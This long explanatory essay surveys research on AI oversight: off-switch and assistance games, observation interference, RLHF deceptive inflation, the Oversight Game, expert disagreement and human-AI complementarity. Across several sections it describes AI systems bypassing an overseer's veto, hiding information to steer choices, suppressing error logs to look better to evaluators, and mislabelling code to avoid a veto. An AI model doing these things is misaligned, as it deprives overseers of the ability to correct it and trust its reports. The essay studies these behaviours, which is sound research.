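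Suppose the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the AI waits, a rational human allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 6 on average. The AI gains 4 by leaving the decision to the human.

Waiting beats switching off by the expected benefit of good actions, and it beats acting at once by the expected harm of bad ones. The AI's incentive to wait is the smaller of these two amounts:

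Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] Pr(U < 0)}.

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The incentive to wait shrinks as the AI becomes more certain, and human error then starts to matter. Suppose the AI is 95% sure that the action is worth 10 rather than −10, and the human gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Acting at once is worth 9 and waiting is worth 8.5, so the AI acts. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the AI should wait only if the human is wrong less often than the AI's own best guess. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a version where the human first sends the AI information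 about her preferences. If she is less than fully rational, the AI will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain.

Designers can't solve this by making the AI as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the AI is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. An AI that is less certain than the evidence warrants defers more but achieves less, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

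They also point out that an AI that knows a person's preferences perfectly could still need an off switch, because the person might know a fact that the AI doesn't. Their game leaves out the opposite case, in which the AI has seen something that the person hasn't.

### When each has seen something different

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let the human and the AI each privately observe something about the state. The AI then has the same three options as before. The two share one payoff, the human is perfectly rational, asking her carries no penalty, and the game lasts a single round. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of strategies with the highest expected payoff.

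They call a party's observation redundant if that party's knowledge of the state is nested in the other's. Their theorem covers both directions:

- If the human's knowledge contains the AI's, there is a best joint plan in which the AI always asks.
- If the AI's knowledge contains the human's, there is a best joint plan in which the AI never asks.

The better-informed party doesn't have to know everything. If a manager has read a full test report and the AI has read only a summary of it, the manager can decide without any loss, even if both are still unsure whether the software is safe.

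Neither rule applies when the human's and the AI's knowledge overlaps. In Garber and colleagues' main example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI has examined the code that would delete the files and knows whether it is legacy code for version 1.0 or modern code for version 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

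| Human sees: her version | Payoff from running legacy code | Payoff from running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes a computer with version 1.0, while legacy code does little harm on version 2.0.

Suppose the AI always asks. If the human has version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. If she has version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The expected payoff is

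(−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

Her refusals on version 1.0 prevent crashes, but they also block legacy code that would have worked. The AI can recover that benefit by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. She gives the same answers as before, and the expected payoff rises to

(3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4.

No other plan does as well unless the human and the AI can share what they know. An AI that wants exactly what the human wants therefore bypasses her half the time, even though she is perfectly rational. In half of those cases, she has version 2.0 and the code fails, so she would have been right to refuse.

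If they pooled their information, they would run the code only when it matched the computer, and the payoff would be 2. Asking selectively brings the payoff closer to 2. Garber and colleagues describe this as implicit communication, because a human who knows the AI's plan can infer from the question that the code is modern.

### More information can mean less deference

Better information for either party can't lower the payoff of the best joint plan, but it can change who decides. In a variant of the same example, the human is equally likely to have version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. The code is equally likely to be type A, which works with 1.0 and 2.0, or type B, which works with 1.1 and 2.0. The AI knows the type.

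| Human's version | Payoff from running type A | Payoff from running type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the human can see only the first digit of her version. She refuses if it is a 1, because the code then does more harm than good on average, and agrees if it is a 2. The AI's best plan is to ask every time, which gives an expected payoff of 1.

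Now suppose she can see the full version number. The best plan is for the AI to run type A without asking and to ask only about type B, which she allows unless she has version 1.0. The payoff rises to 4/3, and the AI consults her half as often. If it still asked every time, she would agree on version 1.1, where type B gains more than type A loses, and the payoff would be 7/6. The AI does better by not asking about type A because her new knowledge is most valuable for decisions about type B.

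Giving the AI less information can have the same effect. In another of Garber and colleagues' examples, an AI offers to fix bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert. An AI that can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs asks permission when there are few or some. One that can't tell "some" from "many" asks only when there are few. If it always asked, an expert would always refuse, and would miss out on repairs that are worth making on average.

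Garber and colleagues also show that letting the AI send the human one more kind of message can lead it to defer to her less. The AI can use its limited messages to help her with the cases where her judgment matters most and handle the rest alone.

The difficulty disappears if the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, because her knowledge then includes the AI's and it can always ask her without any loss. In the file-deletion example, the AI only needs to say "legacy" or "modern". If she tells the AI her version instead, the payoff is also 2, but the AI never needs to ask. A company that wants to keep people in charge therefore has a reason to invest in what the AI reports to them. Telling the AI more of what they know also improves decisions, but it makes their approval less necessary.

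Garber and colleagues argue that an AI bypassing someone can be a concern even when this gives her the highest payoff, because the payoff in a model may not include everything she cares about. She might, for instance, want to be consulted before anyone runs code on her computer.

### Hiding one thing to reveal another

An AI can also influence a decision by changing what the human sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proves that an AI that shares the human's goals must sometimes hide information from her to get the best result.

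In their example, a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. The AI knows which versions work with the rest of her software, but it can influence her choice only by removing versions from the list. Suppose six are available and two work. With the full list, she picks at random and succeeds a third of the time. If the AI removes the four that don't work, she succeeds every time.

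Emmons and colleagues call an action observation-interfering if another action would have the same effect on everything else but give the human a more informative signal in Blackwell's sense. Hiding versions fits this definition, because anyone with the full list could produce the shorter one by deleting entries. But if the user knows that the AI removes exactly the versions that don't work, she can learn from the shorter list which versions work, which she couldn't learn from the full list. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best joint plan without interference when they apply the definition to the AI's whole policy instead of to each action.

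The AI has no need to hide anything if it has no private information or can freely tell the user everything it knows. Emmons and colleagues still expect this interference to matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people may not understand them. A user who doesn't know that the AI has shortened the list could wrongly conclude that a version isn't available. Emmons and colleagues suggest that AI systems could disclose when they filter information and let users override the filter.

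They identify two further reasons for an aligned AI to interfere. One is to learn what the user wants. Suppose she must choose between two computers designed for ordinary processing, and the AI will later choose for her between that kind of computer and one with graphics chips. By making one of today's computers look like a graphics machine, the AI can learn which kind she prefers. This misleads her about her present choice in order to improve the later one. If she could state her preference, the AI would have no reason to do this.

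The other reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a user must choose between two settings. The better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the worse one is worth 0. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better setting. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose wrongly more often when the difference seems small. Under one version of this assumption, a user who learns from the manual that the difference is only 1 picks the wrong setting 27% of the time. A user with the summary expects a difference of 4 and is wrong less than 2% of the time. The average payoff is about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

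Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products. Each product's value was the sum of two random numbers. The human could see one number for each product, and the AI could see the other number for some products. The AI could hide products, which steered her away from poor ones but also kept her from using what she knew about them. When the AI had no private information, each product it hid lowered the average payoff. The more the AI knew, the more products were worth hiding. When the human chose almost at random, the AI did best by hiding all but one product, which meant choosing for her.

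### Training on what the human can see

The AI in these examples is trying to raise the human's actual payoff. A system trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, instead learns to do whatever looks best to the people comparing its behavior, because their comparisons supply its rewards.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study evaluators who see only part of what an AI system did. In one example, an AI installs software and the evaluator reads a log of the results. The AI can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. Suppose a failed installation is worth −4 and not trying is worth 0. If the evaluator sees an error, she scores the work at −4. If the log contains nothing about the installation, she thinks there is a 25% chance that the AI hid a failure and a 75% chance that it never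 tried, so she scores the work at −1. Hiding the error raises the score by 3 points without improving the work.

Training with a more suspicious evaluator can instead teach the AI to provide more evidence of its work than the user wants. In a second example, a successful installation normally produces no message, but the AI can turn on detailed logging that the user would rather not read. If she takes a missing message to mean that the AI skipped the installation, training favors the long log. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

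They call the first behavior deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overrates the AI's behavior, and E⁻ the average amount by which she underrates it. Then

apparent value − real value = E⁺ − E⁻.

Suppose training produces behavior that looks better than the best behavior but is actually worse. The left-hand side must then be larger than for the best behavior, so either E⁺ has risen or E⁻ has fallen. A rise in E⁺ means the AI has gained by making the evaluator overrate it, while a fall in E⁻ means it has sacrificed real value to avoid being underrated. The theorem assumes that what happened completely determines what the evaluator sees.

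One remedy is to give the training algorithm an account of what the evaluator could see and what she would have believed. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small tests with a simulated evaluator. Standard RLHF found the best behavior in none of them, and the corrected version found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. Even with this correction, the evaluator's choices may not reveal enough about what she wants. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI was suppressing errors, so developers can't learn from her feedback how much she minds the suppression. The method also needs an accurate account of her beliefs, which developers of real systems don't have.

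Emmons and colleagues describe a similar installation in which the AI has the opposite incentive. Logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log she wouldn't run it, so her payoff would be 0. If the AI turns logging on, she runs the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. The AI shares that payoff, so it does best by turning logging on, even though the log shows her its errors.

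### When asking takes time

Garber and colleagues assume that asking does not reduce the payoff, and cite earlier work showing that the results of the original off-switch game depend on this assumption. In the file-deletion example, the AI asks when the code is modern, which is half the time, and this raises the expected payoff from 1/2 to 7/4. If each question reduces the payoff by more than 2.5 points, the AI does better by never asking.

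*The Oversight Game* includes such costs in its model and lets the interaction continue over many steps. At each step, an AI agent chooses whether to act or ask, while a human chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. She can change or stop an action only if the agent asks in the same step that she chooses to oversee. The model deliberately excludes forced intervention, so safety depends on the agent choosing to ask.

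The central theorem says that, under certain conditions, if the agent benefits from acting instead of asking at some point, the human can't be worse off as a result. One condition is that she doesn't benefit simply from being asked more often. The other is that a single function captures how each player's changes of strategy affect that player's own payoff. Designers can satisfy both by giving the two players identical rewards, in which case the result is obvious. If each player's reward also has a private part of at most κ per step, the human's loss can be as large as

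4κ / (1 − γ),

where γ is the weight that each step's reward has relative to the one before. With γ = 0.99, a private part of only 0.01 per step allows a loss of up to 4 points.

In one experiment, an agent learned an efficient route across a grid before the researchers added lava. A program playing the human could recognize dangerous moves but didn't know the way to the goal, so it replaced dangerous moves with random safe ones. The agent learned when to ask and the human player learned when to oversee, each doing so in about 28% of cases. The agent reached the goal without touching the lava.

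A second experiment used 144 office and household tasks with incomplete instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock without saying which guests. Two separately trained versions of a language model played the agent and the human. At risky points, the agent asked 99.4% of the time and the simulated human oversaw 99.8% of the time. At safe points, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%.

Both players could see the same situation, and their rewards penalized harmful outcomes the researchers had defined in advance. The experiments therefore show that two systems can learn to direct limited attention where it is needed. They don't test an agent that fails to notice a risk, or a human who knows about a risk the agent can't see.

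Two papers from July 2026 add private information to repeated interactions. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) keeps the AI's choice to act or ask and the human's choice to trust or oversee. The human knows what she wants, and the AI knows something about the quality of its own proposals that she can't observe. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives the human and the AI separate learning methods for a game they play many times. Over time, their average payoff approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the benchmark for good play. They reach that level faster if they agree beforehand on a code the human can use to tell the AI what to do through her actions.

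Repeated interaction can also weaken an AI's reason to defer, because the AI learns more about what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an AI with another source of information might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

### When the AI's goals are in doubt

All of these reasons to defer depend on the AI sharing the human's goals. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that getting an AI to pursue a person's interests at all is a difficult open problem. Even an AI designed to do so may have false beliefs about the person. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Ryan Carey showing that an AI with the wrong initial beliefs about someone's values or rationality can still resist correction.

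When knowledge is nested, so that the AI knows everything the overseer knows, and the AI shares her goals, her veto adds nothing and her mistakes do harm. If the AI might not share her goals, the veto can be worth keeping even though she knows less. Suppose a good action is worth 1 and a harmful one is worth −10, and the overseer blocks half of all harmful actions and, by mistake, 5% of good ones. Her veto reduces the average value per proposed action by 0.05 if the AI proposes only good actions, and raises it by 5 if the AI proposes only harmful ones. The veto is therefore worth having if there is more than about a 1% chance that the AI is of the harmful kind.

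This calculation assumes that a harmful AI would accept the veto, but the off-switch game gives it no reason to. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) tries to supply a reason that doesn't depend on the AI learning anything from the human. It starts from Garber and colleagues' game and gives the AI separate safety objectives, including a penalty for any first move that permanently removes future options. An AI with these objectives would have a reason to keep its off switch working even if it already knew what the human would say, though developers would still have to train an AI to have them.

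When knowledge overlaps, an overseer may not be able to tell a helpful AI from a harmful one by whether it asks permission. In the file-deletion example, an aligned AI runs legacy code without asking, and an AI that wanted to avoid the overseer's veto might do the same. She could require the AI to ask every time, but that would lower the expected payoff from 7/4 to 1. If the AI also had to tell her which kind of code it wanted to run, an honest AI would raise the payoff to 2. A dishonest one could call modern code "legacy" and crash her computer, so she would need some way to check the label before relying on it.

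## When experts disagree, is it because they know different things?

An overseer who can't check an adviser's claim can ask another adviser, but the two may disagree. Suppose one puts the chance that a patch will fail at 20% and the other puts it at 70%. One may have seen something the other hasn't, they may have reasoned differently about the same code, or one may be inconsistent and would have given a different figure the next day. Models of nested and overlapping knowledge describe only differences in what the advisers have seen, so an overseer who relies on those models needs to know whether such a difference caused the disagreement.

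### Finding the cause

An overseer can measure inconsistency by showing an expert the same case twice. Suppose two radiologists read 200 scans, then read them again months later in a different order. They disagree with each other on 20% of the scans, while each contradicts their own earlier reading on 15%. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that each radiologist would call a particular scan suspicious on a given day. Then, averaged over the scans,

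rate of disagreement with each other − rate of disagreement with themselves = average of (p₁ − p₂)².

If the two had the same tendencies on every scan, the right-hand side would be zero, and they would still disagree 15% of the time. Only the other 5 percentage points of disagreement reflect a lasting difference between them. The calculation assumes that neither remembers the scans.

To find out whether a lasting disagreement comes from different information, the overseer can show each expert what the other has seen and ask both again. If they then agree, missing information is the likely cause, although one may just have deferred to the other. If they still disagree, that doesn't prove that either is biased. Political scientist John Bullock points out that perfect Bayesian reasoners needn't agree more as they learn. For example, a shared test result can create a disagreement between two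 doctors who both start out 50% sure that a patient has a disease. Suppose the test is positive. One doctor believes that a positive result is nine times as likely in people with the disease as in people without it, and moves to 90%. The other believes the test is useless and stays at 50%.

Outcomes can show whether an expert's judgment contains anything beyond the written record. Suppose a statistical model uses patients' records to estimate that a group of them has a 10% risk of falling ill, and a doctor is worried about a fifth of the group. If 30% of the patients she worries about fall ill, compared with 5% of the rest, her judgment adds something to the model's prediction. She may have noticed something outside the record, or she may have interpreted the record better. If a better model of the same records removes her advantage, it came from her reasoning and not from extra information.

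### Hard questions with known answers

Results on GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, show that access to more information can help very little. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled people from outside the relevant field got 34% right after an average of more than 30 minutes with unrestricted web access, compared with 25% for guessing. People who had a doctorate in the field, or were studying for one, got 65%, or 74% after discounting questions where they later identified a mistake. The web holds far more facts than any expert remembers, so the outsiders probably lacked the ability to find the relevant ones and reason from them.

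The experts still missed at least a quarter of the questions in their own fields. Their scores don't show whether they lacked a fact, reasoned badly or made a careless mistake. Researchers would have to give them the same questions again to identify the careless mistakes.

Many AI developers report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. It leaves out every question on which the two checkers disagreed, so a high score is weak evidence about how well an AI system handles questions that divide experts.

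### Months of argument about human extinction

Forecasting researchers have also had people share arguments about whether humanity will survive the century, a question whose answer can't be checked yet. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts in fields related to existential risks or superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They could earn money by persuading one another.

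*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2023) reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say that this is less puzzling if participants were looking for confirmation, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong, than if they were Bayesians weighing evidence.

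The tournament was a weak test of sharing knowledge, though. Participants who commented on the announcement recalled hastily written notes and waits of more than a week for feedback, and one would have preferred calls to comment threads. The wording of the questions may also have affected the estimates. One reader of the full results noted that members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought this effect was probably smaller among tournament participants.

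*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a more intensive exchange, in which 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 on reading, online discussion and video calls. The researchers defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group median | Skeptical | Concerned |
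|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same chance, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI surpasses people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

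The gap between the medians shrank by about 5 points, almost entirely because the concerned group moved. The effect of the discussion was even smaller, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. The groups also understood each other's arguments, since each could summarize the other's well.

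Participants also looked for questions, most of them due to be settled by 2030, whose answers would change their minds. The question that would narrow the gap most was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model had abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would bring a typical pair from 22.7 points apart to about 21.5, so most of the disagreement would remain.

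Individuals' estimates could still change a lot. For at least half of the people in each group, some question was about as informative as one whose answer would either lower an estimate from 25% to 6% or raise it to 30%. But the questions that mattered most to the concerned group were about research on aligning AI, while the skeptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power, so evidence that changed one group's estimates would often not change the other's.

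The two groups had underlying differences in how they reasoned. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

These 22 people were unusual because the organizers chose them for how strongly they disagreed. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes more mixed results among scholars who had worked on joint projects with an opponent. About 34% reported that someone had updated their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. One explained that the joint studies had shown when each side's intuition holds. Collaborators who can run a new study have a way to settle their disagreement that is unavailable to people arguing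 about the year 2100.

Early outcomes haven't shown which side of the tournament was right. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a follow-up the Forecasting Research Institute published after July 2025, scored 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. Across all subjects, however, the groups were about equally accurate, and a person's accuracy was almost unrelated to their view of long-term risk.

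The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, which means that many individual errors must have canceled out. Those errors could have come from inconsistency or from differences in information.

### Hanson's argument

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?* (2003) that disagreements like these are not fundamentally about information. He considers people who want to reason perfectly from a shared prior but lack the computing power to do it.

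A simplified version starts with two reviewers who put the chance that a patch will fail at 90% and 50%. As in Aumann's theorem, both figures are out in the open. Consider every possible situation in which they would be openly giving these two figures. Let μ be the probability, according to the shared prior, that the patch fails in a situation of this kind. Averaged over all of them, the reviewers' errors are

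0.9 − μ and 0.5 − μ.

These differ by 0.4 whatever μ is, so at least one reviewer must be wrong on average. A reviewer who stands by 90% must believe the other's figure is 40 points too low on average, and one who stands by 50% must believe the other's is 40 points too high on average.

But μ is the same number in all of these situations, so neither reviewer learns anything about it from what they have privately seen in the code. Someone with enough computing power could calculate μ from the prior and the description of the situations, without looking at the patch, so the reviewers are disagreeing about which of them calculates better.

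Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, conclude that another person's opinion has value even if that person has no new facts. That opinion comes from a different style of analysis and different assumptions, and someone who doesn't know which style is most reliable should average over several.

They also describe a pattern an overseer could look for without knowing any outcomes. A perfect reasoner who has just announced an estimate can't predict whether the other's reply will be higher or lower, as in Aaronson's example of Alice and Bob. In practice people usually can, because the other person stays close to their own earlier figure. An expert whose next answer is predictable in this way isn't making full use of the other's opinion.

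The main reply to Hanson is that people may not share a prior. Cowen and Hanson accept that people with different priors can keep disagreeing whatever they tell each other. But they are suspicious of one common kind of prior, the belief that one reasons better than other people. Suppose John thinks he reasons better than Mary. He would have thought the opposite if he had been Mary, so his belief depends on who he is and not on evidence.

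Aaronson also points to differing priors, though he had expected limits on communication, and perhaps on computing, to explain why honest people disagree. He proved that people with limited computing power and a shared prior can imitate a perfectly rational conversation so closely that no observer could tell the difference. However, the computing needed is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is a billion for agreement to within 10 percentage points (ε = 0.1) nine times out of ten (δ = 0.1). Limited computing could therefore still explain many real disagreements.

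Someone who accepts Hanson's argument still has to decide how far to move toward the other person's view. That depends on how reliable each of them is, which is what they disagree about.

### When pooling facts won't settle it

If two reviewers have read the same code and know the same background facts, their signals are identical. Each one's knowledge contains the other's, so in theory they should give the same answer. If one says 20% and the other says 70%, neither the nested nor the overlapping model describes them. Christiano's concept of epistemic dominance covers differences in reasoning, but an overseer can't use it to decide whom to believe.

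The usual rules for combining forecasts can then mislead. Multiplying the odds works for independent experts, but here it would count the same evidence twice. The precision rule for nested experts is meant for cases where we don't know which expert has seen more, which isn't the problem here.

It is more useful to find the step on which the reviewers disagree. The overseer can ask each reviewer how often the server will time out and how often a timeout will make the patch fail. If they disagree only about how often the server will time out, a load test may settle it. If nobody can test the step, the overseer can compare the reviewers' records on similar cases with known outcomes.

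When there is no test or track record, averaging the reviewers' judgments is a reasonable fallback, since it reduces errors they make independently, but not errors they share. Asking the reviewers who reasons better is unlikely to help, since 94% of the professors in a survey cited by Cowen and Hanson thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague.

### From human experts to AI advisers

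AI advisers may not be as stubborn as the forecasters were. Many of the forecasters had held their views for years, and they were arguing about events that nobody can check for decades. An AI model reviewing code has no such history with the question, and a test may show within minutes whether it was right.

AI advisers may instead agree too easily, as some language models did in the debate experiments. So when two advisers converge after sharing what they know, an overseer can't assume they first disagreed because they had different information. She can check by giving a fresh copy of one adviser the other's conclusion without the evidence. If the copy's answer shifts just as far, the evidence didn't cause the original adviser's shift.

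Testing for inconsistency is easier with AI, because a fresh copy doesn't remember the case. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* put each forecasting question to two older models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, three times. In each run, the model made one forecast before seeing the human forecasters' combined prediction and another afterward. The spread of the initial forecasts measures inconsistency, and the change within each run measures how the model responds to other people's opinions. But a model can give the same wrong answer every time, and three copies that agree are closer to one expert asked three times than to three experts.

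An overseer can give two AI advisers the same documents, but it is hard to make sure they have the same information, because each also brings whatever it learned in training, which nobody can list in full. The same is true of two doctors who trained at different hospitals. But developers can train two models on identical data from different random starting points, which nobody can do with doctors. If those models then disagree about a document both have read, it can't be because one had access to a fact the other didn't.

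## Do people add knowledge that AI systems lack?

A human overseer has experience that no model shares and sometimes knows facts that nobody has written down, but neither guarantees that she can improve on an AI system's answer. To find out whether people still add anything, researchers compare human and AI judgments on the same questions.

### Two ways to measure it

The usual standard is complementarity. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measure how much room there is for a human and an AI together to beat the better of the two. The opportunity is the share of questions that the human gets right and the AI gets wrong, and the risk is the share that the AI gets right and the human gets wrong. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would beat the better one by

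min{opportunity, risk}.

On 3,957 questions related to AI safety, the most common answer among three people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. Only the people's answer was right on 12.7% of the questions, and only Sonnet's was right on 15.5%, so always choosing the better of the two answers would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

The opportunity can overstate what people know, because it counts lucky guesses. Someone who guesses at random among four options will be right on a quarter of the questions the AI gets wrong. If the AI has Sonnet's error rate, random guessing alone produces an opportunity of nearly 9%.

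A stricter measure uses the nesting equation to test whether the human's answer helps predict the truth for someone who already has all the information available to the AI. Random guesses add nothing by this measure. But a person can add information without improving accuracy. If a doctor's disagreement lowers the chance that the AI is right from 90% to 70%, that is worth knowing, but the AI's answer is still more likely to be right than the doctor's.

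### The record up to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The combination did better than people alone when people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

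In one experiment, the AI classified pictures of birds correctly 73% of the time, people 81%, and people with AI help 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right only 55% of the time, and 69% with AI help, which was still worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at deciding when to trust the AI. In over 95% of the systems they reviewed, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision.

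Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, in *Learning to Complement Humans*, designed an AI system around what people could do. They trained a model together with a rule for when to consult a person, so that training could focus on the cases the model would handle alone. On a galaxy-classification task, this reduced the human-AI team's losses by an average of 39% for the simplest model but only about 9% for larger ones. Larger models gain less because they have the capacity to learn more of the cases, so less has to be left out.

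### Splitting the work by confidence

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind looked for a way to combine people with a more accurate AI. They had people and an AI rater judge whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was factually accurate. The AI rater searched the web, selected quotations and reasoned from them to a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with it.

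The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time. Individual people, who could also search the web, were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human majority's verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, about 30 more correct verdicts than the AI alone. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using these same sentences, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new ones.

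They then tested nine ways of helping people rate the sentences where the AI's confidence was low. Individual raters were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% when shown the AI's search results and selected quotations. No other kind of help, including versions that showed the AI's verdict, clearly improved on working alone.

Showing raters the AI's verdict and reasoning raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 86% when the AI was right, but made them less accurate than raters with no help when it was wrong. Showing only the evidence raised accuracy to 79.3% when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. A quotation can be sound even if the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it, and a rater who sees only the quotation can interpret it herself without being exposed to the AI's mistakes in reasoning.

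With more raters per sentence, a majority vote of people who saw the evidence was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, bringing overall accuracy to 91.3%. Practice may explain part of the gain over the unassisted figure of 89.3%, which came from the first round, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. Unassisted individuals improved from 75.1% to 82.7% in a later round. By then the evidence made no detectable difference, and showing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. Splitting the work still helped, with an overall accuracy of 90.3%.

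### A wider range of tasks

The AI in that study was less confident where it was more likely to be wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this holds elsewhere by comparing GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with more than 420 members of the public.

| Task | Human majority | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding facts on the web (FACTS Search) | 69.4% | 86.7% |
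| Reading long passages (QuALITY) | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| Mixed reasoning problems (BIG-Bench) | 29.7% | 61.6% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Expert academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 12.5% | 19.3% |
| Detecting deception (Hidden Agenda) | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Detecting deception (Web of Lies) | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| Detecting sabotage by an AI agent (SHADE-Arena) | 42.2% | 57.8% |

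People outscored the AI only on Hidden Agenda, by one question out of 60. The combined results exclude a ninth set, of short factual questions, because the AI got 98.3% of them right.

The best way of splitting the questions between people and the AI got 69.3% right, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. That is about four more correct answers out of 952, too few to rule out chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence couldn't be used to identify these questions. On the deception and sabotage tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

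Xu and colleagues still found differences when they read the disagreements. In Hidden Agenda, people caught social manipulation while the AI caught technical threats. In SHADE-Arena, people noticed behavior that resembled everyday fraud, and the AI noticed sabotage buried in routine operations. This looks like overlapping knowledge, but nobody had a rule for telling in advance which cases people would catch and which the AI would.

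On 122 questions where the AI was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. Their accuracy clearly improved only on questions the AI had right. The researchers also had the AI divide each question into smaller tasks and pass the uncertain ones to people. This improved results on reading passages and finding facts, worsened them on GPQA, and made no difference on deception. In the deception tasks, the AI divided up the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, so no one was asked to judge whether the speaker was acting suspiciously.

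Shi and colleagues then chose tasks that left more room for people to contribute. They reviewed over forty benchmarks and selected only ones on which a screening model scored below 70%. Their opportunity of 12.7% therefore applies to tasks that are hard for AI, and it would be smaller on tasks where AI rarely fails.

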